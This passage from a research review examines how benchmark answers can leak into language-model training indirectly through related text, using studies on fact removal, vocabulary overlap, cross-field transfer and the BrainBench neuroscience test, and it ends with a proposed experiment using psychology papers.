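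The Olmo result is the least reliable of the three. After five passes there was no difference on the held-out half, and part of the later lead appeared because the clean model's score fell from 57.4% to 51.0%. Exact duplicates gave Olmo almost no advantage on held-out items. The lead appeared sooner in both Qwen models, and exact duplicates helped them about as much as semantic ones.

The amount of duplication is also realistic only in a limited sense. People often write simple Python functions, so MBPP problems have many natural duplicates, whereas the researchers found none for MuSR. They also duplicated half the test at once, so duplicates made up 5% of the training data. Over ten passes, the model was trained on 40 duplicates of each seen item. A neuroscience finding that appears in a few psychology reviews would be repeated far less. Most such reviews would be in the pre-training data,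 where the finding would also be mixed with much more text.

### When the answer is a fact about someone

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Leakage Trap*, used leaked data from recommendation tests, in which a model predicts which films or books a user will like. They fine-tuned Vicuna-7B, an open language model, on this data and then built several recommenders on top of it. The in-domain data was a 10% sample of the target dataset, including part of its test set. The out-of-domain data came from six other sources, including music, news, sports products and location check-ins.

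They measured performance by AUC, which is the probability that a recommender ranks an item the user liked above one the user didn't. Random guessing gives 0.5. On MovieLens-1M, a set of a million film ratings, in-domain data raised the AUC of three recommenders by 14% to 25%, with the largest rise from 0.70 to 0.88. Out-of-domain data lowered the AUC by 12% to 26%.

A mixture of the two had no consistent effect. Across seven recommenders and two datasets, AUC rose in six cases and fell in eight. One of the recommenders, BinLLM, turns patterns in users' past choices into short codes. Its AUC rose 6.0% on films and fell 9.1% on books. When Zhang and colleagues rebuilt BinLLM on the much larger LLaMA-3.1-70B, the mixture changed its AUC by less than 2%.

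The out-of-domain data was six times as large as the in-domain sample, so the lower scores may be due to its quantity rather than its source. Format also mattered. Data from Epinions, a product-review site, lists each user's history in the same way as the film data and barely affected the results, while data built from music tags or product attributes lowered them considerably. None of these sources could have revealed which films a MovieLens user liked, so they resemble topical text at best.

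The in-domain result is more useful because the researchers separated the user–film pairs that had leaked from those that had not. With in-domain data, BinLLM's AUC rose by 29.3% on leaked pairs and by only 2.6% on the others. On the book dataset, the rises were 11.1% and 1.0%. This is the opposite of the MuSR result, probably because the questions are of a different kind. A model can learn a method for solving murder mysteries, but to know whether a particular user liked a particular film, it largely needs to have seen the answer in training.

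The exact sizes may not be reliable, however. A random 10% sample should contain about a tenth of the test pairs. Even if BinLLM had ranked those perfectly against everything else, its score of 0.76 on the remaining pairs would limit its overall AUC to about 0.80, but the reported figure for in-domain leakage is 0.85. The experiments used separately drawn samples, but that alone seems unlikely to explain the difference.

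### Removing facts from the training text

Facts about the world are a better analogy for the cedar question than film ratings are. Oji, Braun and colleagues (2026) ran the cleanest experiment on such facts in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions*. They tested whether a model that learned a fact in English can use it in Persian. They continued training a small English model on about 60 billion tokens of Persian web text, making several versions of the model by removing different sentences from the text. Then they tested each version on 500 facts, such as where Albert Einstein died, with one right answer and four wrong ones for each fact.

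The wrong answers came in two sets. The close set used plausible alternatives, such as other cities in the region that a person's name suggests. The random set used answers to other questions of the same type. The table gives accuracy in Persian.

| Persian training text | Share removed | Close wrong answers | Random wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | – | 46.6% | 61.6% |
| No sentences naming both subject and answer | 0.6% | 40.0% | 54.2% |
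| No sentences naming the subject | 8.5% | 32.4% | 42.4% |
| Neutral sentences in place of those naming the subject | 8.1% | 28.0% | 35.2% |
| No random selection of other sentences | 7.8% | 47.2% | 61.4% |

The original English model, which had no Persian training, scored 26.0% and 31.4%, so these are better baselines than the 20% expected from guessing. Removing a large amount of text that named neither the subjects nor the answers had no effect. Removing every sentence about the subjects lowered the score by 14.2 points when the wrong answers were close to the correct one. Sentences that named both the subject and the answer accounted for slightly less than half of that loss, although they made up only 0.6% of the text.

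The other 7.6 points came from sentences that named the subject but not the answer. Oji and colleagues suspect that the answers were often nearby, so this gain may not show that a model can learn a fact from text that doesn't state it. For example, one sentence may name Einstein and the next may say that he died in Princeton. A filter that checks one sentence at a time will keep both, although together they state the answer. Other sentences may give partial clues, such as that Einstein worked in Princeton. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

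The neutral sentences, which repeated the subject's name in Persian without giving any relevant fact, are the closest thing here to purely topical text. Accuracy was 4.4 points lower with them than when the name was absent. The researchers suggest that the sentences may have weakened what the model knew from English, or that so much repeated text may have harmed the model more generally.

Topical knowledge does help when the wrong answers are easy to rule out. Even with no Persian sentences about the subjects, accuracy was 10 points higher with random wrong answers than with close ones. A Persian name suggests an Iranian city, which is enough to reject Berlin but not to choose between Shiraz and Isfahan. Text from a related field could therefore raise the score on a specialised benchmark without containing any answers, if some options are obviously out of place. Topical knowledge doesn't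 help with the cedar question, because all four options would sound reasonable to someone who had read only the textbook chapter.

### Facts that survive removal

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, ran a similar test in a single language and saw a much smaller drop. They trained small models similar to GPT-2 on English Wikipedia and tested 3,221 facts whose subject and answer appeared together in at least ten sentences. A fact counted as learned only if the model preferred the right answer to the alternatives, about 30 on average, in three different phrasings. For the learned facts, they removed every sentence that named both the subject and the answer, and sentences that named only one unless that name was very common. A new model trained on the remaining text scored 17.3%, down from 20.5%. On a different corpus, accuracy fell by 3.7 points.

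The net drop was small because gains on some facts partly offset larger losses on others. The first Wikipedia model had learned about 660 facts, and the second failed on 261 (about 40%) of them. The second also got roughly 160 facts right that the first had missed. The researchers suggest that removing a fact can also remove a plausible wrong answer to another question. For example, with fewer mentions of Warsaw in the training text, a model may correctly choose Prague as the Czech capital. Some of these changes may just be chance, since they trained each model once and shuffled the data separately.

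That still leaves about 60% of the learned facts intact. Some may have survived because the filter missed an alternative name, because the model could combine separate sentences, or because it guessed well. Sindlinger and colleagues cite work by Christoph and colleagues, who saw models recall facts without any matching sentences and attributed this to a bias towards common answers and to transfer from related facts.

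They then looked for the sentences that had taught the model the 261 lost facts. For this they used influence functions, which estimate how much a model's loss on a question would change if one training text were missing. For a training text $z$ and a question $z'$, the estimate is

$$I(z, z') = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, z')^{\top} H^{-1} \nabla_\theta L(\theta, z)$$

Each gradient $\nabla_\theta L$ shows which changes to the model's internal numbers $\theta$ would most alter its loss on that text. The matrix $H$ describes the curvature of the loss around the trained model. A sentence scores highly if learning it would change the model in much the same way as learning the answer.

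Among the ten highest-scoring sentences for each fact, 66% named only the subject or only the answer, and 19% named both. A few stated the same kind of fact about something else, such as another country's capital. This suggests that text without the answer contributes to factual accuracy, but the estimates are crude. The scoring method favours very short fragments, such as a city and a date at the top of a news report, and sentences with one name are far more common than sentences with two. A high score also doesn't show that removing the sentence would change the model's answer.

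### Tests closer to a benchmark

Benchmark questions are usually more complicated than "Where did Einstein die?" In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) started from an early stage in the training of OLMo-2, whose developers have published its data and intermediate versions. They chose questions that the model had just learned to answer, replaced documents in the stretch of training before that point, and repeated that stretch.

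The first experiments tested simple facts. Replacing documents that named both the subject and the answer lowered accuracy, but it stayed 31 to 67 points above the accuracy of always choosing the most common answer. Replacing every document that named either one removed this advantage, but required replacing 17% to 44% of the documents. Accuracy on other facts barely changed. Documents from earlier training may explain why accuracy stayed so high when only the documents naming both were replaced.

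For each multiple-choice question, the researchers used the question and its correct answer to search for the 1,000 most relevant documents, once by keyword and once by embedding similarity. In the 7-billion-parameter OLMo-2 model, replacing the documents from the keyword search cut accuracy on the chosen MMLU questions from 84.8% to 46.8%. With the embedding search, it fell to 57.1%. On SciQ, a science test, accuracy fell from 80.6% to 50.6% and 55.0%, respectively. Adding relevant documents raised accuracy on another set of SciQ questions, which the model had not yet learned, from 11.9% to 59.4% with the keyword search and 49.6% with the embedding search.

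The drops probably overstate how much a finished model depends on these documents. A model can easily forget an answer it has only just learned, and the choice of questions made the starting accuracy high. Godey and colleagues also found pages with MMLU questions and answers in OLMo-2's data, so some of the replaced documents may have been direct contamination.

The experiment is still useful because the researchers asked GPT-5 to read a sample of the matched documents. Depending on the test and the search method, it judged that 40% to 92% were on the question's topic, but only 10% to 61% contained enough information to answer it. For a question about what herpetologists study, a page about preparing for a zoology degree gave enough of the answer because it mentioned that they study reptiles, while a page explaining the difference between reptiles and amphibians did not. A search limited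 to biology sources could easily miss the first page, which leaked the answer, and flag the second, which was only on the same topic.

The keyword search was better than the embedding search at finding documents with answers, and it also changed accuracy more in every comparison, as one would expect if those documents were responsible. But the keyword search also tended to pick longer documents. For MMLU in the larger model, it replaced 16.0% of the tokens, against 9.7% for the embedding search, so the amount of text replaced might explain some of the difference. Retraining the model after removing only the documents with answers, or only the topical ones, would have settled the matter, but Nadkarni and colleagues did not do this.

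Given these experiments, the review article is a much bigger concern for the cedar question than the textbook chapter. The foreign-word experiment is harder to interpret. It may work like a sentence describing Einstein's job in Princeton, which makes the right answer more likely without stating it. However, none of the factual experiments tested reasoning from one scientific result to another. Kirchenbauer and colleagues came closest when they trained on invented events and found that accuracy also rose on events they had left out.

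The *Hubble* models, which were designed for studying memorisation, could help to answer this. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens, and made two versions of each. One version trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with additions that included questions from MMLU and from PopQA, a test of facts about people, places and works. They randomly chose how many times to insert each question, from zero to 256. Comparing the two versions on the questions that were never inserted would show whether leaked factual questions help with unleaked ones, as leaked stories did on MuSR.

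Wei and colleagues found that models memorise an inserted text less well when the rest of the corpus is larger, and that they can forget it if it doesn't appear again. A single psychology review may therefore have little effect in a very large corpus, while a finding repeated in many reviews may have more. Researchers could measure this directly by using the same random design but inserting reviews and textbook chapters instead of test questions.

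## Does shared vocabulary predict how much one field helps another?

Until someone runs that experiment, a benchmark builder who worries about leaks into a neuroscience benchmark has to guess which other disciplines matter most, and the obvious guess is the closest ones. Researchers have several ways to measure how close two fields are that take little compute, and they have checked some of these measures by training models on one field and testing them on another. But most of those tests measured perplexity, and a model can become much better at predicting a field's text without answering more questions correctly.

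### Measures of closeness

Most studies compare word lists. Researchers count the words in a sample of each field's text, ignore very common ones such as "the", and keep the $k$ most frequent of the rest. If $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the lists for two fields, their overlap is

$$O(A,B) = \frac{|V_A \cap V_B|}{k}$$

Suppose the five most frequent words in neuroscience are *neuron*, *cortex*, *memory*, *sleep* and *depression*, and in psychology they are *memory*, *sleep*, *student*, *anxiety* and *depression*. Three of the five match, so the overlap is 60%. But "depression" in neuroscience often means a lasting weakening of the connection between two neurons, while in psychology it usually means a mood disorder. Without that match, the overlap is 40%. Word lists can also make two fields look further apart than they are, because "odour" in one paper doesn't match "smell" in another.

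The percentage also depends on how long the word lists are and how much text the researchers sampled, so figures from different studies are not comparable. *Domain Adversarial Fine-Tuning as an Effective Regularizer* (2020) gives an overlap of 36.6% for news and legal text, its closest pair, using lists of 10,000 words. *Effective Transfer Learning for Low-Resource Natural Language Understanding* (2022) gives more than 60% for politics and literature, but with lists of 50,000 words.

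Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, take word frequency into account. Let $Q(w)$ be the share of a benchmark's words that are the word $w$, and $P(w)$ the same word's share of a training corpus. Their measure, unigram cross-entropy (UCE), is

$$\text{UCE}(Q,P) = -\sum_w Q(w) \log_2 P(w)$$

The result is in bits, and a lower figure means a closer match. For example, if half the words in a tiny benchmark are "sleep" and half are "memory", a corpus in which each makes up one word in 1,024 scores 10 bits. If "sleep" is twice as common in another corpus and "memory" is one-eighth as common, that corpus scores (9 + 13) / 2 = 11 bits. Both words could still be among the 10,000 most common in each corpus, in which case the two corpora would have the same word-list overlap with the benchmark.

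Embedding similarity can detect that "odour" and "smell" are related. In *Investigating Continual Pretraining in Large Language Models*, Yıldız, Punia and colleagues (2024) calculated it for each pair of fields, using 10,000 samples from each field. Because this measure compares whole fields, it can't show whether a handful of psychology papers restate the findings that a neuroscience benchmark tests. It is also sensitive to the kind of text. In their results, Wikipedia fields formed one block of high similarity and academic fields formed another.

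Researchers can measure how closely two fields are related without relying on wording by counting how often papers in one field cite the other, how many references the two fields share, or how many papers authors have labelled with both subjects. These counts reflect how findings spread more directly than shared vocabulary does, but a psychologist may cite a neuroscience paper only for its statistical method. The counts also miss textbooks, blogs and forum posts, which often have no references or subject labels.

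### GPT-2 on 22 fields

*M2D2* (Reid, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) provides the most detailed record of how training on one field changes a model's predictions in others. Its dataset contains 8.5 billion tokens of text in 145 subdomains, grouped into 22 broader fields, half from Wikipedia and half from academic papers. The researchers continued training separate copies of a 112-million-parameter GPT-2 model on different fields, then measured each copy's perplexity on the other fields.

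Some pages belong to more than one field, such as Wikipedia's page on biotechnology, which comes under both biology and engineering. If that page were in the biology training text and the engineering test text, the model would be tested on a page from its training data. Reid and colleagues therefore built their test sets only from pages with a single label at the same level of the hierarchy. This rule prevents such direct contamination, but a biology page can still contain the same information as an engineering page. The rule also removes the pages where two fields overlap most, so the results may understate how much a related field helps with ordinary text.

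The table gives perplexity on ten academic fields. The last column shows the lowest perplexity that training on any other academic field achieved.

| Field tested | No extra training | Same field | Mathematics | Best other field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear sciences | 25.5 | 9.8 | 13.6 | 13.2 (condensed matter) |
| Statistics | 22.7 | 11.0 | 19.6 | 13.6 (quantitative biology) |
| Condensed matter | 29.7 | 12.5 | 21.2 | 13.3 (nonlinear sciences) |
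| Computer science | 26.8 | 15.4 | 22.0 | 18.2 (statistics) |
| Economics | 28.2 | 15.9 | 25.0 | 14.0 (statistics) |
| Physics | 32.7 | 17.1 | 35.8 | 17.9 (condensed matter) |
| Quantitative biology | 30.1 | 22.6 | 38.8 | 24.8 (physics) |
| Astrophysics | 31.6 | 15.5 | 43.2 | 22.1 (physics) |
| Philosophy | 32.9 | 24.4 | 57.2 | 29.0 (art) |
| Art | 35.1 | 27.7 | 66.1 | 30.4 (philosophy) |

Reid and colleagues report results for the original model and for transfer between fields in separate tables. The two sets of results appear to be comparable, because both are averages over a field's subdomains and the researchers put them side by side elsewhere in the paper.

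Training on mathematics papers cut perplexity on nonlinear sciences from 25.5 to 13.6 but raised it on art from 35.1 to 66.1. Loss per token, which is the logarithm of perplexity, therefore fell by $\ln(25.5/13.6) = 0.63$ on nonlinear sciences and rose by $\ln(66.1/35.1) = 0.63$ on art. The increase on art is probably due to forgetting, since the model was no longer training on ordinary prose. Mixing psychology papers into a web corpus should cause much less forgetting.

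Related text can even be more useful than text from the target field. Training on statistics papers lowered perplexity on economics to 14.0, while training on economics papers lowered it only to 15.9. The likely reason is that M2D2 has 450 million tokens of statistics and only 11 million of economics. Removing a small discipline from a training corpus might therefore have little effect on a model's fluency in that discipline if a large related field remains.

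The effect can depend on which field is used for training and which for testing. Training on papers in quantitative biology, which includes arXiv's neuroscience category, cut perplexity on mathematics from 26.1 to 13.7, but training on mathematics papers raised perplexity on quantitative biology from 30.1 to 38.8. Neither the overlap of two word lists nor the cosine of two vectors can predict this difference, because both measures are the same in either direction.

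### What the correlation with vocabulary shows

Reid and colleagues nevertheless call vocabulary overlap a strong predictor of transfer. For each Wikipedia subdomain, they listed the 1,000 most common nouns and counted how many were also among the most common in M2D2 as a whole. They did the same for verbs, adjectives and named entities, then correlated these counts with average perplexity across all the subdomains. They report positive correlations, from 0.77 for adjectives to 0.85 for verbs, which would mean that more overlap goes with worse predictions. Since they conclude the opposite, they presumably left out the minus signs.

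This correlation compares each subdomain with the whole collection, so it suggests that text with a widely used vocabulary is good general training material. To find out whether training on psychology helps with neuroscience more than training on geology does, a benchmark builder would need a correlation over pairs of fields.

Reid and colleagues also looked at which words the models had learned to predict differently. Between the fields that helped each other most, 87.7% of the 1,000 most affected words were general ones, such as "the", compared with 74.3% between distant fields. Much of the benefit of related text therefore seems to come from ordinary language. However, the researchers counted a word as specific to a field only if it was almost absent from every other field. By that standard, "hippocampus" would be a general word because psychologists use it too, so the 87.7% may include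 some shared technical vocabulary.

The source of a text often mattered more than its subject. Training on Wikipedia's mathematics pages lowered perplexity on mathematics papers from 26.1 to 19.6, but training on academic papers in other subjects lowered it to 15.1 on average. Reid and colleagues made ten such comparisons, five with academic test text and five with Wikipedia test text, and training on the same source gave better results than training on the same subject in eight. The exceptions were papers on art and philosophy, for which most of the other academic fields were sciences. By the researchers' own figures, same-subject text from the other source helped with papers on mathematics and physics, and slightly with Wikipedia's pages on culture, although they write that it was always worse than no extra training.

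Even training on art papers lowered perplexity on mathematics, from 26.1 to 22.9. The model may have learned what an academic paper looks like, including how authors cite, hedge and introduce results, since it can't have learned much mathematics from papers about art. Psychology and neuroscience journals share these conventions, so training on psychology papers would probably lower perplexity on neuroscience papers even if the psychology papers contained no neuroscience findings.

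### Two other tests of similarity

*Don't Stop Pretraining* (Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues, 2020) compared four kinds of text using lists of 10,000 words. News articles and Amazon reviews shared 40% of their words. Both overlapped strongly with text like that used to train RoBERTa, a model that learns by predicting hidden words, while biomedical and computer science papers overlapped much less with everything else. The researchers then continued training a separate copy of RoBERTa on each kind of text and measured each copy's loss on all four.

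| Extra training text | Loss on biomedical papers | Loss on computer science papers | Loss on news | Loss on reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.32 | 1.63 | 1.08 | 2.10 |
| Biomedical papers | 0.99 | 1.63 | 1.69 | 2.59 |
| Computer science papers | 1.43 | 1.34 | 1.92 | 2.78 |
| News | 1.50 | 1.82 | 1.16 | 2.16 |
| Reviews | 2.23 | 2.44 | 2.27 | 1.93 |

Training on one kind of text never lowered the loss on another, so shared vocabulary at best limited the harm. Training on news did little harm to results on reviews, which is consistent with their 40% overlap. But training on reviews more than doubled the loss on news, from 1.08 to 2.27, a larger increase than computer science papers caused. Gururangan and colleagues point out that reviews are much shorter than the other documents, a difference that word lists don't capture.

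These results partly conflict with those from M2D2, where training on one academic field lowered perplexity on another in 84 of 110 pairings. Biomedical and computer science papers also share an academic style, yet training on biomedical papers left the loss on computer science papers unchanged. Forgetting may have cancelled out a gain. The starting models also differed, and RoBERTa may have had less to learn about academic prose than the small GPT-2 did.

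Yıldız and colleagues used M2D2 to test embedding similarity on larger models, with up to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained GPT-2 on 159 of the 236 subdomains they counted (Reid and colleagues count them differently), one after another. In one version, each subdomain followed those most similar to it, and in another the order was random. The table gives average perplexity on each subdomain just after the model had trained on it.

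| Model size | No extra training | That subdomain only | Similar subdomains first | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 million | 27.90 | 20.36 | 19.46 | 21.04 |
| 345 million | 21.54 | 18.58 | 16.58 | 16.84 |
| 774 million | 18.89 | 14.43 | 14.33 | 15.13 |
| 1.5 billion | 17.36 | 12.43 | 12.28 | 13.89 |

Training on similar text helped models of every size, but the gain was no more than 0.15 points in the two largest once they had also trained on the subdomain itself. Similarity looks more helpful in the comparison with random order, though Yıldız and colleagues tested only one random order. Ordering the subdomains by similarity also kept Wikipedia separate from academic papers, so some of the advantage may come from grouping text by source.

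If a model has already been trained on plenty of neuroscience, adding psychology may not make it much better at predicting neuroscience prose. But an average over a whole field can't show whether psychology papers reveal particular results.

### Word frequencies and benchmark scores

Kim and colleagues tested whether shared vocabulary also predicts correct answers. They trained models with 0.4, 1.3 and 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on different web corpora and evaluated them on ten benchmarks. Almost every benchmark word appeared in all the corpora, so the corpora differed mainly in how often each word appeared. On every benchmark, models were more accurate when trained on corpora with lower UCE, meaning word frequencies closer to the benchmark's.

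Web corpora differ in many other ways, including quality, so the researchers also varied the vocabulary within a single corpus. They combined the word frequencies of seven science and common-sense tests, then ranked each document lower if removing it would bring the corpus's word frequencies closer to those of the tests. They trained new models on either the top 20% of documents or a random selection, using 70 billion tokens in both cases.

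With documents from FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, the selection lowered UCE from 11.32 to 10.93 bits. Average accuracy on the seven tests rose from 59.1% to 61.9% in a model with 1.3 billion parameters, and from 62.8% to 64.6% in one with 3.3 billion. On four other tests, it rose by only 0.8 points in each model. Choosing text that resembled the benchmarks therefore raised scores on them more than on the other tests.

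Direct copies explain little of this gain. Using a second corpus, DCLM, Kim and colleagues removed every document they had flagged for sharing 13 consecutive words with a test, repeated the selection and retrained the smaller model. It kept 3.4 points of the original 4.1-point gain. But this check would miss answers worded differently. A document with the right vocabulary for a question is more likely than most to answer it, as Nadkarni and colleagues found with their keyword search, so some of the remaining gain could be indirect leakage. To find out, someone would have to read the selected documents and remove the ones that contain answers.

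Selecting documents by meaning worked no better overall than selecting them by words. BETR, which selects documents by their embedding similarity to the same seven tests, also raised accuracy on them, but by less than word-based selection in three of four comparisons.

The largest model in the study had 30 billion parameters. Its developers normally gave it a second stage of training on about 2 trillion tokens, which raised its MMLU score from 71.2% to 75.6%. When the web part of that data was limited to the documents closest to the target vocabulary, the model reached 74.3% with 200 billion tokens. This is weak evidence that vocabulary matters, because Kim and colleagues report no run on 200 billion tokens with randomly selected web pages, which might have done nearly as well.

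UCE also failed to rank corpora correctly for tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English. None of the corpora was an academic discipline, so the study doesn't show how well UCE would rank psychology against geology for a neuroscience test.

### Lower perplexity without more correct answers

Perplexity is calculated from the average loss over every token in a text, so it can fall without the model getting better at predicting the one token that an answer may depend on. For example, a model might have a perplexity of 20 on a 100-token abstract of the cedar study, in which "weakly" is the only token that reveals which cards the smell helped with. If training on the psychology textbook lowered the loss on each of the other 99 tokens by 0.1, perplexity would fall to $20 \times e^{-0.099} \approx 18.1$, but the model would be no better at choosing between "weakly" and "strongly".

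Training on the review might do the reverse. If it raised the probability of "weakly" from 0.2 to 0.8 and changed nothing else, the loss on that token would fall by $\ln 4 \approx 1.39$. Averaged over 100 tokens, this reduction would lower perplexity only to about 19.7. The textbook would therefore look more helpful when measured by perplexity, even though only the review would have taught the model the answer.

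Many multiple-choice tests use the model's probabilities, but only the differences between options affect the score. The same is true of BrainBench, which compares the perplexity of two versions of an abstract.

A model's loss on a field's text can get worse while its accuracy on that field's tasks improves. When Gururangan and colleagues trained RoBERTa on news, its loss on computer science papers rose from 1.63 to 1.82. After further training on labelled examples, the news-trained model still did slightly better than the original on two computer science tasks. Its score for identifying relations between scientific terms rose from 77.3 to 79.2, and its score for identifying why a paper cites another rose from 63.0 to 66.4. The second gain is well within the variation between runs, and the first may be too. Training on computer science papers instead lowered the loss and raised the scores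 more, to 80.8 and 75.4, so the two measures agreed when the training text came from the target field.

Yıldız and colleagues found a weaker connection when they tested their 345-million-parameter model on questions from BIG-bench, a large collection of tests. The model's arithmetic got worse as it trained on Wikipedia and generally improved when it moved on to academic papers, while its general knowledge did roughly the opposite. But arithmetic did not improve during training on nonlinear sciences, even though Reid and colleagues had found that this field lowered perplexity on mathematics papers more than any other, to 11.0. Mathematics papers contain little arithmetic, so predicting their text is a different skill from adding numbers.

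Perplexity can still be a useful guide to accuracy. *Exploiting Vocabulary Frequency Imbalance in Language Model Pre-training* (2025) reports that when models used a token vocabulary of 196,000 instead of 24,000, their loss on the 2,500 most frequent words fell by about 0.11 and their average benchmark accuracy rose. The paper attributes the improvement to the many frequent words that training text and benchmarks share. But the larger vocabulary changed how the models processed text on every subject, so the result can't show whether training on one field helps a model answer questions about another.

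## What happens when a model trained on one discipline is tested on another?

The simplest experiment would be to train a model on one field's papers and test it on another field's benchmark. BrainBench, a neuroscience benchmark, suits this well because it can test even models small enough for a university laboratory to train from scratch. But so far, researchers have trained such models only on neuroscience. The most similar experiments with several disciplines either tested judgement about social science research or removed one subject from the training text and kept related subjects.

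### BrainBench

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, built BrainBench to test whether models can predict the results of experiments. Neuroscientists rewrote the results in 200 abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023, leaving the background and methods unchanged. A typical change swapped the roles of two brain regions or turned "decreases" into "increases", with enough further edits to keep the abstract coherent. The test-taker sees both versions and has to pick the original.

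The researchers didn't ask the models for an answer. They measured each model's perplexity on the original abstract and on the altered one, and counted the version with the lower perplexity as its choice:

$$X_{\text{chosen}} = \begin{cases} X_{\text{orig}} & \text{if } \text{PPL}(X_{\text{orig}}) < \text{PPL}(X_{\text{alt}}) \\ X_{\text{alt}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The 171 neuroscience experts who passed the study's checks scored 63.4%, where guessing would give 50%. Their score rose to 66.2% on the fifth of answers for which they rated their own expertise highest. Fifteen language models with roughly 7 to 180 billion parameters averaged 81.4% and beat the experts in all five subfields: behavioural and cognitive neuroscience; cellular and molecular neuroscience; systems and circuits; the neurobiology of disease; and development, plasticity and repair. The models largely agreed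 with one another about which questions were hard (an average correlation of 0.75) but hardly agreed with the experts (0.15). Models trained on the same literature would agree in this way whether they had learned its general patterns or the same leaked results.

To see what the models relied on, Luo and colleagues showed them only the sentences with altered results, and accuracy fell sharply. In another test, they mixed sentences from different abstracts in the same subfield, so the text still covered the right kind of neuroscience but no longer described a single study. Accuracy also fell in this test, but by less. General neuroscience context therefore helped somewhat, and the details of the particular study helped more.

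This is good evidence that the models had not simply memorised the result sentences, but weaker evidence against indirect leakage. A model that had learned the cedar finding from a psychology review would also need the background sentences to recognise the study, because "improved recall of weakly encoded pairs" could describe many studies without the details about smell and sleep.

The researchers also looked for memorised abstracts. They compressed each text with zlib, a common compression program, and divided the result by the model's perplexity:

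$$\text{ratio}(X) = \frac{\text{ZLIB}(X)}{\text{PPL}(X)}$$

A high ratio means that a text is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict, which suggests that the model has seen it before. The Gettysburg Address, which probably appears many times in training data, had a high ratio, but the BrainBench abstracts showed no sign that the model had seen them before.

However, the same check also missed papers that were certainly in a model's training data. The makers of Galactica, a model for scientific text, disclosed what it was trained on, so Luo and colleagues could compare the ratios for preprints in that data with those for preprints that appeared later. The two sets overlapped heavily. The check can therefore miss a paper that a model was trained on once, word for word. The researchers suggest that models store such papers as general patterns. A model might also keep a paper's main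 result but lose its wording, and the ratio can't distinguish these possibilities.

A paraphrase would be even harder to detect. Learning the one word that gave away the cedar result could determine the model's answer to a BrainBench question, but in the earlier example it lowered the abstract's perplexity only from 20 to 19.7. The ratio would rise by about 1.4%, too little to stand out from the ordinary differences between abstracts.

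Testing models on articles published after their training data ends offers better protection. Galactica's training data ended in July 2022, Llama 2's in September and Falcon's in December, so the data should not include articles from 2023 or reviews that cite them. A preprint could still have reported a result earlier. Luo and colleagues reasoned that this was more likely for articles from January than for articles from October, and they found no link between publication date and difficulty in the three models they tested (the correlations were between −0.03 and 0.03). But this comparison would miss leaks that were equally common all year. It also does not cover newer models, whose training data may include the articles themselves and several years of psychology papers that cite them.

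### Training on neuroscience alone

Luo and colleagues then trained Mistral-7B, one of the fifteen models, on another 1.3 billion tokens of neuroscience published between 2002 and 2022. It scored 3 points higher on BrainBench, which is six more correct answers out of 200. They call the improvement significant, but their statistical test compared the perplexity of the real abstracts before and after training, not the number of correct answers. Although perplexity clearly changed by a large amount, the gain in accuracy could be chance. Since over a billion tokens from the target field added so little, Mistral had probably already learned most of what such text could teach a model of its size.

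Nobody outside the company knows what data Mistral was originally trained on, so the next study, *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (Luo, Sun and Love, 2024), trained a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2 from scratch on the same 1.3 billion tokens. It scored 63%, about the same as the experts. The study used a new tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, built from neuroscience papers. Training from scratch with GPT-2's usual tokenizer gave a lower score. The new tokenizer keeps more names of brain regions and neurotransmitters whole, and GPT-4 associated about a quarter of its tokens with neuroscience, compared with an eighth for the usual one. Fine-tuning an existing GPT-2 on the neuroscience papers gave 63.5%.

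The table puts these scores beside others from the two studies.

| Test-taker | Parameters | Training text | BrainBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | – | – | 63.4% |
| GPT-2, from scratch | 124 million | Neuroscience | 63% |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 124 million | General, then neuroscience | 63.5% |
| GPT-2 Large, from scratch | 774 million | Neuroscience | 72% |
| TinyLlama | 1.1 billion | General | 70.5% |
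| Phi-3 | 3.8 billion | General, selected for quality | 82.5% |
| Average of 15 models | About 7 to 180 billion | Mostly general | 81.4% |

With 200 questions, a score of 63% has a standard error of 3.4 points, so the match with the experts is approximate, but the score is still clearly better than guessing. The training text contained no preprints and nothing from BrainBench, so the small model must have reached its score by learning from earlier neuroscience.

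GPT-2 Large, trained only on neuroscience, did about as well as TinyLlama, a larger model trained on general text. The 15 larger models averaged about 9 points more than GPT-2 Large and 11 points more than TinyLlama. Luo and colleagues attribute such differences to a combination of model size and the quality of the training text. Some of the gap with GPT-2 Large could also come from the larger models' training on text from outside neuroscience, including psychology, but it's impossible to tell how much from these scores.

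### The experiment with psychology papers

Luo and colleagues, the researchers behind BrainBench, ask what would happen if the training text included related fields like psychology, and suggest that the result would measure how closely fields are connected. Luo, Sun and Love announced the experiment as future work, which they say is possible with small models because researchers control all of the training text.

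No one appears to have published a test of this. In *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) returned to the same corpus and trained 27 GPT-2 models on it, but they varied the token order and kept the discipline the same. Cost is unlikely to be the main obstacle to a cross-discipline test, since one paper could include that many models.

Neither of the 2024 papers gives a detailed plan. To show what psychology contributes, the experiment would need at least four models of the same size:

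| Training text | What its BrainBench score would show |
|---|---|
| Neuroscience | The starting point |
| Neuroscience and psychology | Whether psychology adds anything |
| Neuroscience and the same amount of geology | Whether any extra scientific prose would do as well |
| Psychology | How far psychology can replace neuroscience |

M2D2 showed that training a model on papers from one science often lowers its perplexity on papers from another. The geology model matters because the researchers would need to know whether that general fluency also produces correct answers.

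The existing corpus would need sorting first, because its neuroscience journals include *Neuropsychologia*, *Psychophysiology*, *Social Cognitive and Affective Neuroscience* and *Sleep*, which all publish work that might also count as psychology. If these journals stayed in the neuroscience text, the first model would already have been trained on some psychology, and the second model's gain from psychology would be understated. All four models should also use the same tokenizer. Luo, Sun and Love found that the tokenizer alone can change the score, and Luo, Xu and colleagues criticise earlier perplexity comparisons between models with different tokenizers, including one by some of the same researchers.

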